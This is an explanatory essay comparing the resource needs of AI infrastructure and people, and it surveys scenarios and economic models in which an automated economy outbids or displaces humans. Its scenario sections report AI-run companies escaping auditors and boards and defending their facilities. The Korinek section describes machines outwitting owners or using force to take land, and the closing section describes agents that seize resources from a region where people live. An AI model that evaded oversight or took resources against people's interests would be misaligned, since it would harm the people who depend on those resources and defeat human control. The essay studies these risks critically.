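# The Physical Needs of AI Infrastructure and of Human Life

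## What machines and people each need from the Earth

People and AI infrastructure both need energy, water, land and minerals from the Earth, but only people have to eat, drink and breathe. AI infrastructure means the data centres, chips, power plants, cooling systems, factories and robots needed to build and run artificial intelligence. Some writers on the risks of AI see a danger in this difference, because a ruler who poisons a river also drinks from it and a data centre does not.

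Rulers who cause or permit environmental harm are also exposed to it, but to varying degrees. A ruler may live upstream, buy water from elsewhere, or die before the poison takes effect. This exposure restrains decision-makers only if the harm reaches them, they know where it comes from, and escaping it would be harder than stopping it.

Even a ruler who never drinks from a river has some reason to keep it clean, because the farmers, soldiers and taxpayers he relies on drink from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) emphasizes this dependence, arguing that economies and states have so far relied on people and have eventually collapsed when they failed to support basic human needs. An economy that ran on machines alone would neither need clean drinking water nor depend on people who do.

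### From the mine to the cooling loop

AI hardware starts as ore. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that an ordinary rack server of about 15.8 kg contains 12.3 kg of iron and its alloys, 1.4 kg of aluminium, 1 kg of copper, 60 g of tin, 10 g of tungsten, 1.2 g of gold and 0.3 g of tantalum. AI servers contain more copper and aluminium, though manufacturers don't disclose their exact designs.

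Most of AI's arithmetic happens on graphics cards. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates the damage from making a card by dividing it into a processor, memory chips, a circuit board, a heat sink and a casing. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's A100, a widely used card, contains 32 elements and that heavy metals account for about 90% of the hardware.

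Factories make the chips after the ore is mined and before the card is assembled. Schön and colleagues report that the main processing of a silicon wafer alone takes over 1,000 steps, more than 50 types of equipment and about 300 chemicals. Factories rinse the wafers in ultra-pure water, which is far cleaner than drinking water, and a single large factory can use up to 38 million litres of water a day.

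The finished chips go into a data centre. According to *Energy demand from AI* (2025) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), servers use around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% in the most efficient large sites to over 30% in inefficient ones. Batteries and backup generators provide electricity during power cuts.

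Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove. In a liquid-cooled rack, metal plates pressed against the chips transfer heat to a circulating liquid, which carries it to a heat exchanger. The building then releases the heat outdoors, often by evaporating water. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026).

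A data centre that uses no water on site can still use a great deal indirectly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 750 million litres of water and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that competition pushes companies to install each new generation of accelerators (specialised AI chips) and retire the old one early. Mines and factories therefore have to keep supplying the same buildings.

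### Food, water, air and heat

Spacecraft engineers have the clearest accounts of what a human body needs, because a sealed cabin has to supply everything that the Earth normally provides. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) allows each astronaut an average of 3,035 kilocalories of food and at least 2.5 litres of drinking water a day. The National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support*, using 1990 space-station figures, lists daily needs of about 0.62 kg of dry food, 0.83 kg of oxygen and 3.6 kg of water in food and drink per person. Water for washing, laundry and flushing brings the total to 31 kg.

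In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) set a household minimum of 7.5 litres of water per person per day for drinking and preparing food. It based the figure on breastfeeding women who do moderate physical work in warm weather, so that it would cover most people in most places. The WHO has since replaced that guidance. At 7.5 litres a day, the water for training Grok 4 would supply about 270,000 people for a year. The minimum doesn't include the much larger amount of water needed to grow the food.

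A body also has to shed heat, and a person who cannot do so will die even with plenty of food and water. *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* (Ewert, Downs and Keener, 2021) gives NASA's reference values for an 82 kg astronaut, who produces 88 watts asleep and 139 watts in normal waking activity. Of the 139 watts, 91 leave as dry heat and 48 through evaporation of moisture. During hard exercise, most of the heat leaves through evaporation, which carries off 653 of 826 watts in the second 15 minutes.

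One high-end AI processor of the kind that trained Grok 4 draws up to 700 watts, as much as five waking astronauts give off. But eight billion human bodies, at roughly 100 watts each, give off far more in total than data centres use, about 800 gigawatts. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of 55 gigawatts. People get their energy from food, and growing food takes far more land than generating the same energy as electricity.

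Engineers and economists would use "subsistence" for the smallest flow of resources that keeps a person alive or a machine in service. The size of this flow doesn't show how long each can go without it. A server can start again after a year without power, but a person cannot survive a week or two without water and must breathe continuously.

### Inputs and tolerable conditions

In ordinary use, the word "needs" covers both materials that are used up and surrounding conditions such as temperature. NASA's engineers separate the two. Their brief lists food, water and gas as inputs, and lists a cabin temperature between 18 and 27 °C and limits on humidity under environmental regulation. Ecologists make a similar distinction. *Biotic Interactions*, a textbook chapter from Milne Publishing, defines resources as materials that an organism uses up, leaving less for others, and conditions as physical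 parameters such as temperature, acidity and humidity.

Inputs are what a person or machine uses up or occupies, such as energy, land, fresh water and minerals. Tolerable conditions are the ranges of temperature, air, pressure, radiation and chemistry in which a person or machine keeps working. Two parties can compete for an input, because a hectare that one occupies is unavailable to the other. Neither can use up a temperature, but it may be tolerable to only one of them.

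Writers who warn about AI do not always separate the resources machines would take for their own use from those they would destroy as a by-product. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. The story ends with the loss of resources "critical to human survival but non-critical to machines", such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. The companies might take land because they want it for something like solar panels. Oxygen would be lost as a by-product, since solar-powered machines have no use for it, and a law that rationed land would not protect it.

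Inputs and conditions sometimes overlap. Oxygen is an input because a body consumes it, and also a condition because the body works only within a certain range of oxygen pressure. A gas turbine needs oxygen as much as a person does, but a solar panel needs none. Using up inputs also changes conditions, as when a power station burns gas and releases exhaust into the air that its neighbours breathe. Whether machines and people compete for inputs is still a separate question from whether they need the same conditions. They might compete fiercely for electricity even where machines work well and people live well in the same climate, or they might need different climates and hardly compete at all.

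Putting the two questions together gives four combinations.

| | Same tolerable conditions | Different tolerable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same inputs** | Two villages on one river | People and a self-sufficient machine economy, in the feared case |
| **Different inputs** | A miner and a canary | People and the microbes at deep-sea vents |

Two villages that share a river may quarrel over irrigation for generations, but a dead river would ruin both, which limits what either will do to it. That limit can disappear for the upstream village, which can foul the water after drawing its own. A miner and a canary eat different food, but carbon monoxide kills both, so they share an interest in good air without being rivals. Microbes that live on chemicals from the sea floor, in heat and pressure no person could survive, for the most part neither affect people nor are affected by them.

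The feared case is a self-sufficient machine economy, meaning machines that can maintain, power and reproduce themselves without human labour. Like the rival villages, it would need land, metals and water that people also need. Like the tolerant microbes, it might keep working after the air or the heat had become deadly to people. How well real equipment would work in such conditions is not obvious and has to be measured. Chip factories, for example, need cleaner water than people do, but they purify it themselves, so a polluted river might only raise their costs.

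In ecology, the competitive exclusion principle holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely when the same resource limits both, according to Macmillan's *Summary of Chapter Concepts*. They can coexist when a different resource limits each. By that reasoning, it matters little that people and data centres both use copper, unless copper is what runs short first. The principle describes populations that do not trade or pass laws, so it is more useful for identifying which scarcities to look for than for predicting their outcomes.

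### Indifferent does not mean hostile

Machines could cause the feared harm without hating people. A data centre is indifferent to a river only in the sense that it would run equally well if the river were dead. Similarly, when a city pumps its groundwater below the reach of tree roots, the trees die even though no one meant to harm them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials through ordinary buying and selling alone, without any coordinated bid for power. If machines can use land or energy more profitably than people can, prices rise, and people can become unable to afford necessities even while the economy grows. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which pushes every company towards automation regardless of which company takes which step. Critch therefore looks for remedies in weaker competitive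 pressure as well as in AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction.

A machine economy indifferent to people would harm them only by taking what they need or spoiling the places where they live. The damage would therefore depend on its size, its location and what it emits, whereas a hostile power would pursue people wherever they lived. Sparing people might then take few resources, if somebody who controlled the machines wanted to. But people could not end the harm by settling a grievance or making peace, because it would not come from hostility.

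The hardware's needs also do not determine who makes the decisions. Today's data centres have owners, regulators and neighbours who all need breathable air, and developers may succeed in training AI systems to give weight to human welfare. The claim about the river applies in full only if control passes to systems that neither suffer the harm nor give weight to those who do.

### Evidence about an economy that does not yet exist

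No self-sufficient machine economy exists, so for now AI infrastructure can operate only where its workers can. The IEA's inventory of a data centre includes lighting and office equipment for staff. Its 2026 update describes a supply crunch in gas turbines and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, that the agency expects to last at least until the end of 2027. People run the supply chains for both products. *When AI Rents Humans* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) discusses a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical tasks because AI "lacks hands".

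The evidence on what would happen without those workers is indirect. Scenarios and economic models can show what follows from assumptions about growth and scarcity, but not how likely those assumptions are. History can show whether powerful people ever cleaned up pollution because they were exposed to it too, and how often they paid to avoid it instead, but it includes no powerful actors without bodies. Measurements of heat, humidity and corrosion can establish how far people and current equipment tolerate the same conditions, though future equipment may be tougher.

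Today's data centres, which operate under human owners and human law, are real examples of competition for electricity, water and land. Physics can limit growth, because all the energy used eventually becomes waste heat, but knowing the limit isn't enough to predict when growth would reach it. Studies and tests of orbital computing, which runs data centres on solar-powered satellites, are relevant to whether machines could get their energy and release their heat away from the Earth.

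## Scenarios in which an automated economy uses up what people need

### The production web

Critch's story of the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with researchers publishing an algorithm that can handle ordinary language and make plans. Competing technology companies turn it into a "management assistant" that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle disputes.

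In Critch's scenario, companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and lose business, so the management assistant spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can operate with no input from outside the group. One of them then produces an assistant that does software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, robots and software replace the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

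In this scenario, oversight fails while people's lives are improving. The companies sell people many goods at very low prices. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies that leave no paper trail for auditors. Courts judge monopolies by whether consumers are worse off, so it is hard to bring a case while consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the machines are benefiting people or just keeping them content.

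People eventually agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, but by then the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and a fatal loss of farmland, drinking water and oxygen follows. Critch describes this last stage in a single sentence and does not say which company uses up the oxygen, or for what.

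### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch describes four versions of the scenario, each with different actors. In one, software replaces programmers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence.

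A much faster version starts with bargaining programs that a digital-currency company releases to the public. Within a year one of the programs controls major real-estate companies and is giving away houses. In the second year the programs begin to cover the Earth's surface with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out. All four versions end with the same sentence about land, water and oxygen, but only the fast one describes how the land would be used up.

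Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who leads. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by eliminating slower producers, so correcting or closing one company would not stop the rest. Critch adds that changing the whole group's plan can be easier than holding back one walker.

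The four versions change the order of events, but all assume that the more automated competitor wins, so they do not count as four separate pieces of evidence. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against automation. Critch himself cites policy research in which competition over safety has sometimes pushed standards up or towards the middle.

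### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar network in 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve human life, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then imagines replacing the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, the chief executive with software and the shareholders with an automated investment fund, each time because it is profitable. In the last step, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing even though nothing it produces is for people.

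The simplest case involves only two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Both could expand indefinitely even if no one else wanted steel.

Alexander doubted that such loops would form except by accident. He reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people and the next have to sell to those companies, so every chain of demand should lead back to a person. He was also concerned about very long chains, in which a hundred small mismatches between what one company makes and what the next one needs could add up to a large one. He expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy had time to develop.

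In Alexander's version, the danger to the living world comes from an incomplete goal. An automated company that aims to maximise shareholder value might pave over the Amazon for profit. It might even destroy South America and kill many of its own shareholders, because its goal doesn't include keeping them alive.

### Would a company let its owners starve?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want), questioned the production web in the comments on Critch's post. He asked where in the scenario a company whose AI really served its shareholders would spend resources against their interests. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and reinvest as much as they can, but not why the proceeds would stop reaching the owners. If food or oxygen ran desperately short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it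 had worked to build factories.

Christiano also estimated how much owners would lose to competitors by keeping some income to live on. If the average owner reinvested 99% of income and one group reinvested only 95%, by his estimate the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The group would still be thousands of times richer than before. For anything in fixed supply, such as land, share matters more than wealth, so the group might be able to buy only half as much, though that would still leave it far from starvation.

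Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagines an automated chief executive that at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the system to stop checking, even if it warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Companies can agree on simple aims such as higher production but not on complicated ones such as safeguarding human values, and the simple aims gradually prevail.

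Christiano considered a system clearly misaligned if it kept its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wanted. His disagreement with Critch was therefore partly about what "misalignment" means. Both saw how people could lose control, but they disagreed about where an extra researcher would do the most good. Christiano favoured work on the AI systems, while Critch favoured work on the bargaining between those who use them.

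They also disagreed about whether powerful people would act in time. Another commenter sided with Christiano, noting that the United States, its allies and China produce around 40% of the world's output and already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. AI advisers, if they were honest, would tell their leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else. Leaders who knew this would hold back, provided that the rival governments could make a deal.

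### Priced out, or no longer supplied

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. Both begin with the loss of wages, which are the main way people pay for what they need. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

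One route to absolute disempowerment is the bidding contest for land, energy and raw materials, which the economist Anton Korinek has also modelled formally. Another requires no shortage. As people's share of spending falls, companies stop making what people need and turn to more profitable work for AI, and the supply chains for necessities decay. A fertiliser plant, for example, might close for lack of paying customers while land and gas were still plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues expect resource-intensive goods to become more expensive before some necessities disappear from sale. Entertainment might stay abundant even if people had too little food, because it would need little except cheap computation.

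A law that reserved farmland for people would stop machines from outbidding farmers for land, but it would not keep the fertiliser plant open. A guaranteed income would help in both cases, as long as it kept pace with prices.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of critical notes, argues that people as a whole would not become poor even though wages would disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could push their pay down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. The notes describe the pressures to emit heavily or stop producing food as unconvincing, and call for concrete cases in which someone would have a strong incentive to do either. They rate extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, as about ten times more likely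 than the disempowerment of everyone by systems that remain aligned.

Jan Kulveit replied that people may find it hard to buy a representative share of an economy during radical technological change. Property and taxation also depend on a state that enforces them. He observed that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government uses it, and that human owners could end up in the same position. Another commenter thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings lost their power through rebellion, including the execution of one king, and the threat of further rebellion. On that reading, the nearest parallel would be a violent takeover by AI.

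Even if the notes are right about who would hold the wealth, their argument is stronger for air than for food. A small elite of human owners would need breathable air and could not easily keep it to themselves, so they would have reason to preserve it for everyone. But they could feed themselves from a small fraction of today's farmland, so they would have less reason to preserve the rest.

### Industrial dehumanization

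By 2024 Critch was also arguing that some owners would allow all this because they would not mind it. He used the term "industrial dehumanization" for the growth of industries that serve machines at the expense of industries that serve people, and he put numbers on the risk. He estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which could do the full range of human intellectual work, and die out as a result. He estimated a further 50% chance that people would survive that stage but then gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He placed most of that additional risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. His estimates left a 15% chance of survival.

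The forecast relies heavily on what Critch calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the change, and to gain power from it until AI replaced them too. An AI system could perfectly obey an owner who tolerated this change and still help to end human life, so making AI more obedient would not solve the problem.

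Critch's evidence came from talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI. He thought that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. Conversations within one profession are a weak guide to the views of investors, officials or voters. His 50% figure is also a personal judgment. In the 2021 comments, he had given at least a 10% chance to a similar course of events, in which rival cultures gradually gave up control of their technology until humanity died out.

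One reader answered that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold the large majority of economic and political power. The reader argued that these people would be more likely to lack agreement on whether the danger was real and which policies would end it than the will to act. AI could help them agree on both, and a gradual process would give them years to use it. This is a good reply to the idea that a willing minority could carry everyone else along. It is a weaker reply to the concern about rising land prices, which can ruin people without anyone choosing that outcome.

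Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines: healthcare, agriculture, food science, education, entertainment and environmental restoration. Companies that earn money from people have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Critch wants humanity to gain the kind of hold over regulators that a successful industry lobby has, and he co-founded a healthcare company partly for this purpose.

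Sceptics asked how people could keep such a hold without economic, political or military power. Critch conceded that they could not, and said that humans must, almost by definition, retain some power over machines to avoid extinction. Another reader feared that industries run by AI would take all the resources, leaving none for healthcare. The remedy is subject to the same bidding for resources as everything else, since a hospital that cannot afford electricity cannot look after its patients. Farming and environmental restoration would at least protect land and water directly, whereas healthcare companies would do so only if they lobbied for clean water and good harvests as well as for hospitals.

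### How far a story can carry the argument

Step-by-step scenarios like Critch's can show that an outcome is conceivable, and they let critics challenge specific steps. Christiano's question was effective because it pointed to a missing step between companies producing more and their owners receiving nothing.

But adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture and less likely to happen exactly as described. Critch answers that many different routes lead to the same outcome, but this holds only if competitive pressure is as strong in reality as in the scenarios, and only observation can show whether it is. The claim that machines would use up what people need also requires separate evidence. None of these scenarios establishes how much land, water or oxygen the machines would use, or whether these resources could run out.

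### An economy already past its limits

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated safe limits for pressures such as climate change, land conversion and nutrient pollution, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. On this view, which comes from ecological economics, an economy aimed at endless growth already treats the human habitat as expendable, and AI developed to serve it would pursue the same aim more effectively. Greater efficiency would not be enough to prevent the damage, because companies that learn to make something with fewer resources tend to make much more of it.

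The people who run today's economy have crossed planetary boundaries even though they breathe the same air as everyone else. Their own exposure to the damage has therefore been a partial restraint at best, which reduces the contrast between human rulers and machines without bodies. But crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious damage without making the planet unlivable, and today's economy still depends on people as workers and customers.

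The argument's step from the economy to the AI is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues warn that developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. But companies mostly train their systems to do particular tasks, and a system can add to growth without having growth as its goal.

Their remedies include caps on energy and material use, limits on computing, and taxes on environmental damage. They would also replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any single aim to an extreme. A cap suits Critch's diagnosis because it limits total use by all companies. But a government has to be able to enforce it, and in the production web scenario, governments lose track of the companies well before land and water run short.

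## Economic and decision models of competition for land and energy

### Two populations on one piece of land

In the production web scenario, people lose their farmland and water, but the story leaves out what the land cost and who sold it. An economic model can fill that gap. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, drops the usual distinction between people as consumers and machines as investments. In his model, both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour, whether or not the machines are conscious or want anything. People eat food and machines use electricity, he told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same".

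Both populations follow a rule that Thomas Malthus proposed for people in 1798. A population grows when each member gets more than subsistence, shrinks when each gets less, and holds steady when each gets exactly enough. The simplest version of the model has one all-purpose good:

Y = T^a × (Ah × Lh + Am × Lm)^(1 − a)

Y is total output, and T is an input in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lh is the number of people and Lm the number of machines. Ah and Am measure how productive each person and each machine is. The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on the fixed input. In a competitive market, a is also the share of output that goes to the owners of that input as rent. The formula adds human and machine labour together, so it assumes that machines can do any work that people do.

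Because T is fixed, doubling the workforce produces less than twice the output. A competitive wage equals the output that one more worker adds, so each machine that joins the workforce lowers the wage of everyone already working.

Suppose that a = 1/2, T = 1, Ah = 1 and Am = 4, and that a person and a machine each need 0.1 units of output to keep going. Without machines, the human population grows until output can just support it. A hundred people produce 10 units (the square root of 100), or 0.1 each, so the population settles at 100.

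At that point one machine would add 0.2 units and need only 0.1. If people own all the land, they gain by adding machines until the last one produces only what it needs to run. The economy then supports about 133 people and 67 machines. A person's wage is 0.025, a quarter of subsistence, and people live mainly on rent. If machines own the land instead, the rent pays for more machines, and their number reaches 400. A person working in that economy would earn 0.0125, an eighth of subsistence.

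Ownership of the land can also be divided. With these numbers, people have to own five-ninths of it to be as numerous as they were before the machines came.

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| People | 133 | 67 | 20 | 0.025 |
| People five-ninths, machines four-ninths | 100 | 200 | 30 | 0.017 |
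| Machines | 0 | 400 | 40 | 0.0125 |

Output is highest where there are no people, so growth figures alone would not show that anything had gone wrong. Korinek considers it a fallacy that an economy needs people to buy its products. In the last row of the table, machines produce everything for other machines, much like Scott Alexander's steel and mining companies.

Even when people own everything, machines help them only if (1 − a) × Am/sm is greater than Ah/sh, where sm and sh are the subsistence needs of a machine and a person. Here the two sides are 20 and 10. If a machine did the work of fewer than two people, it would take more from the land than it gave back, and the economy would support the most people with no machines.

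The Malthusian rule fits people badly today because families in rich countries do not have more children whenever their incomes rise. The figures are better read as the number of people the economy could support. If the population stayed at 100 and kept the land, each person would get 0.125 units, a quarter more than subsistence.

### Three conditions under which people survive

Korinek then allows for many goods and a general production function, and lets machines become more and more productive. Wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

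- people keep the property rights, and machines get only what they need to run;
- machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that go into goods for people;
- human labour remains essential for something that machines cannot do without.

Property rights protect people's lives better than wages do. If the machines in the example become ten times more productive, so that Am = 40, the land can support about 1,026 people if they own it, but the wage falls to 0.0025. Korinek notes that the machines in this economy could be legally free and still have nothing, because all the rent would go to people.

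The condition on fixed inputs concerns the overlap between what people and machines need. If the two needed entirely different things, machines could multiply without limit and never raise the price of bread. The condition is strict. Machines that needed sunlit land, but no fresh water or soil, would still bid against farmers for that land. One proposed way to meet the condition is to move machine industry off the Earth.

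Even if people and AI infrastructure came to need entirely different inputs, that would protect people only from being outbid. The model does not account for smoke, heat or poison that could make conditions intolerable for people.

Machines still need human labour, but robotics companies are trying to end that dependence, so it is the least secure of the three protections.

### How people could lose the land, and how they might keep it

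Machines cannot own land under present law, so the worst row of the table needs an explanation of how ownership would change. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes ways this could happen inside and outside the market. Machines that started with some property could accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also outwit their owners or use force. Korinek cites computer viruses as programs that already absorb resources without permission.

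Companies can already own land. Korinek regards large technology companies as forerunners of his artificial agents because they absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, and their shareholders have very limited control. He lists signs that fit the model, including rising wages for programmers, rising land prices in Silicon Valley and a falling share of income for labour. These are weak evidence for the model because they all have other possible causes, such as planning rules that restrict building.

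He proposes three policies. A subsistence income would regularly pay people enough to live on. A "human reservation" would give people restricted property rights, which could mean land they may use but not sell to the highest bidder. Governments could steer technology, perhaps towards tools that make human work more valuable or machines that need less land.

In the worked example, paying people an income and reserving land for them have the same effect. A hundred people living beside machines earn about 1.7 units in wages and need another 8.3, which is exactly the rent on five-ninths of the land. Outside the example, the two could differ greatly, because a fixed payment buys less food as land prices rise, while a reserved field keeps producing the same harvest.

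Supporting people also becomes easier as machines improve. A hundred people need 10 units of output, which is a third of the economy's 30 units when Am = 4 but less than 3% of its 390 units when Am = 40. In the second case, rent from about 5% of the land would cover what their wages did not. Because the cost would be so small for the economy, people's survival would depend on whether anyone with the power to pay it, or to enforce people's rights, chose to do so.

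### Would wages fall below subsistence?

Economists disagree about how far wages would fall. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimated a roughly one in three chance that AGI would push wages below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. Its arrival would be like a vast increase in the labour force without enough other inputs to keep everyone productive.

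Barnett expects factories, roads and railways to be the scarce inputs in the short run. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American rail network would be an enormous project. AI could speed up construction and research, so he thinks wages might rise for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As progress slowed, the fixed supply of land and energy would increasingly hold wages down.

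In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduces the number of workers until wages recover. If machines do the same work for less energy than a person needs, wages can stay below subsistence. Barnett also answers the common argument that people would always have a comparative advantage, meaning that machines would give up relatively little by leaving some work to them. Barnett replies that this shows people and machines gain by trading, but not that a person's wage would buy enough to eat.

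The economist Philip Trammell replied in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that theory alone does not settle whether wages rise or fall. Let K be the amount of capital, including robots, L the amount of human labour, and A and B the productivity of each. If output is simply AK + BL, adding robots leaves the wage at B. If people and robots still make each other slightly more productive, adding robots raises the wage. Wages reliably fall when robots are perfect substitutes for people and crowding also makes output grow less than proportionally with inputs, as when output is the square root of AK + BL. Korinek's formula has both features.

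Trammell thinks crowding is weak at present because natural resources receive a relatively small share of income. In Korinek's formula, the fall in wages depends heavily on land's share of income, a. If the effective workforce grows a thousandfold while land, technology and each person's skill stay the same, wages fall by 97% when a = 1/2 but by only 29% when a = 0.05. The large wage losses in the worked example partly reflect its high value of a.

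However, today's small share is not a reliable guide to a much larger economy. Korinek's formula fixes the share at a, but the real share could rise as land became scarcer. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) puts mining at 1.2% of American GDP, but lists natural resources among the inputs that could come to dominate income because their supply does not grow with the rest of the economy.

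Trammell also found that wages could collapse without a shortage of land. If machines become productive enough on their own, companies stop investing in equipment for human workers and invest in production without workers instead. People are left with worse tools, and their wages fall towards zero unless the technology that helps them also improves fast enough.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes the best case that workers as a group would gain from AGI. If a small, representative part of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced exactly as it did before, it could earn its old wages there. In an efficient economy, this move cannot raise total output, so those workers must already contribute at least as much in the AGI economy. Total wages therefore cannot fall, but they become a vanishing share of income because nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the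 computing needed to do the same job.

Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production also depends on land or some other finite resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. He adds that AGI might expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would rise even if it did not. In the worked example, people's total income also rises, from 10 to 13.3, when they own the land. Restrepo assumes that people own it, which is the first of Korinek's conditions and the one most in doubt.

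*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017), an earlier formal study, also found that new technology would raise average wages under plausible assumptions. One of these is that investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. That assumption might well hold if robots became cheap while land and food became expensive, but workers would still have to buy the more expensive food with their wages.

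Demand for human company might also support people's incomes. Forethought describes goods such as concerts, which people value partly because a person is performing. Even a mild preference for such goods could in principle keep labour's share of income high once machines had made everything else plentiful. Forethought doubts that this would last, partly because going to a concert would mean giving up time with increasingly impressive machine-made entertainment. Performers would also struggle to earn a living if machines held the land and had no demand for concerts, because their only customers would be other people with almost nothing to spend.

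Living standards need not fall with wages. Barnett himself expects that people could live on investments, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as wages collapse. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. People with neither investments nor public support would still go hungry on a wage below subsistence.

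These arguments concern the long run, while near-term forecasts address different problems. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models 2026 to 2030 as a period when AI takes over a growing share of mental work and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

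### An agent that takes what it does not value

Machines in a market have to pay for land, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might take it without paying. Writers on AI risk have long argued that systems with very different aims would all seek resources, since energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled this argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

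The model divides the universe into regions, one of which is home to people. Each region is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if the region's score is the same whatever its final state.

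Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and also yields new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch is available there that uses only resources the agent has left idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one of the agent's best plans then takes resources from that region. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best plan takes them.

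The result holds even if the agent cares a little about the human region. Suppose the agent's score for the region can vary by at most d. The agent still takes the region's resources if they raise its total score elsewhere by more than d.

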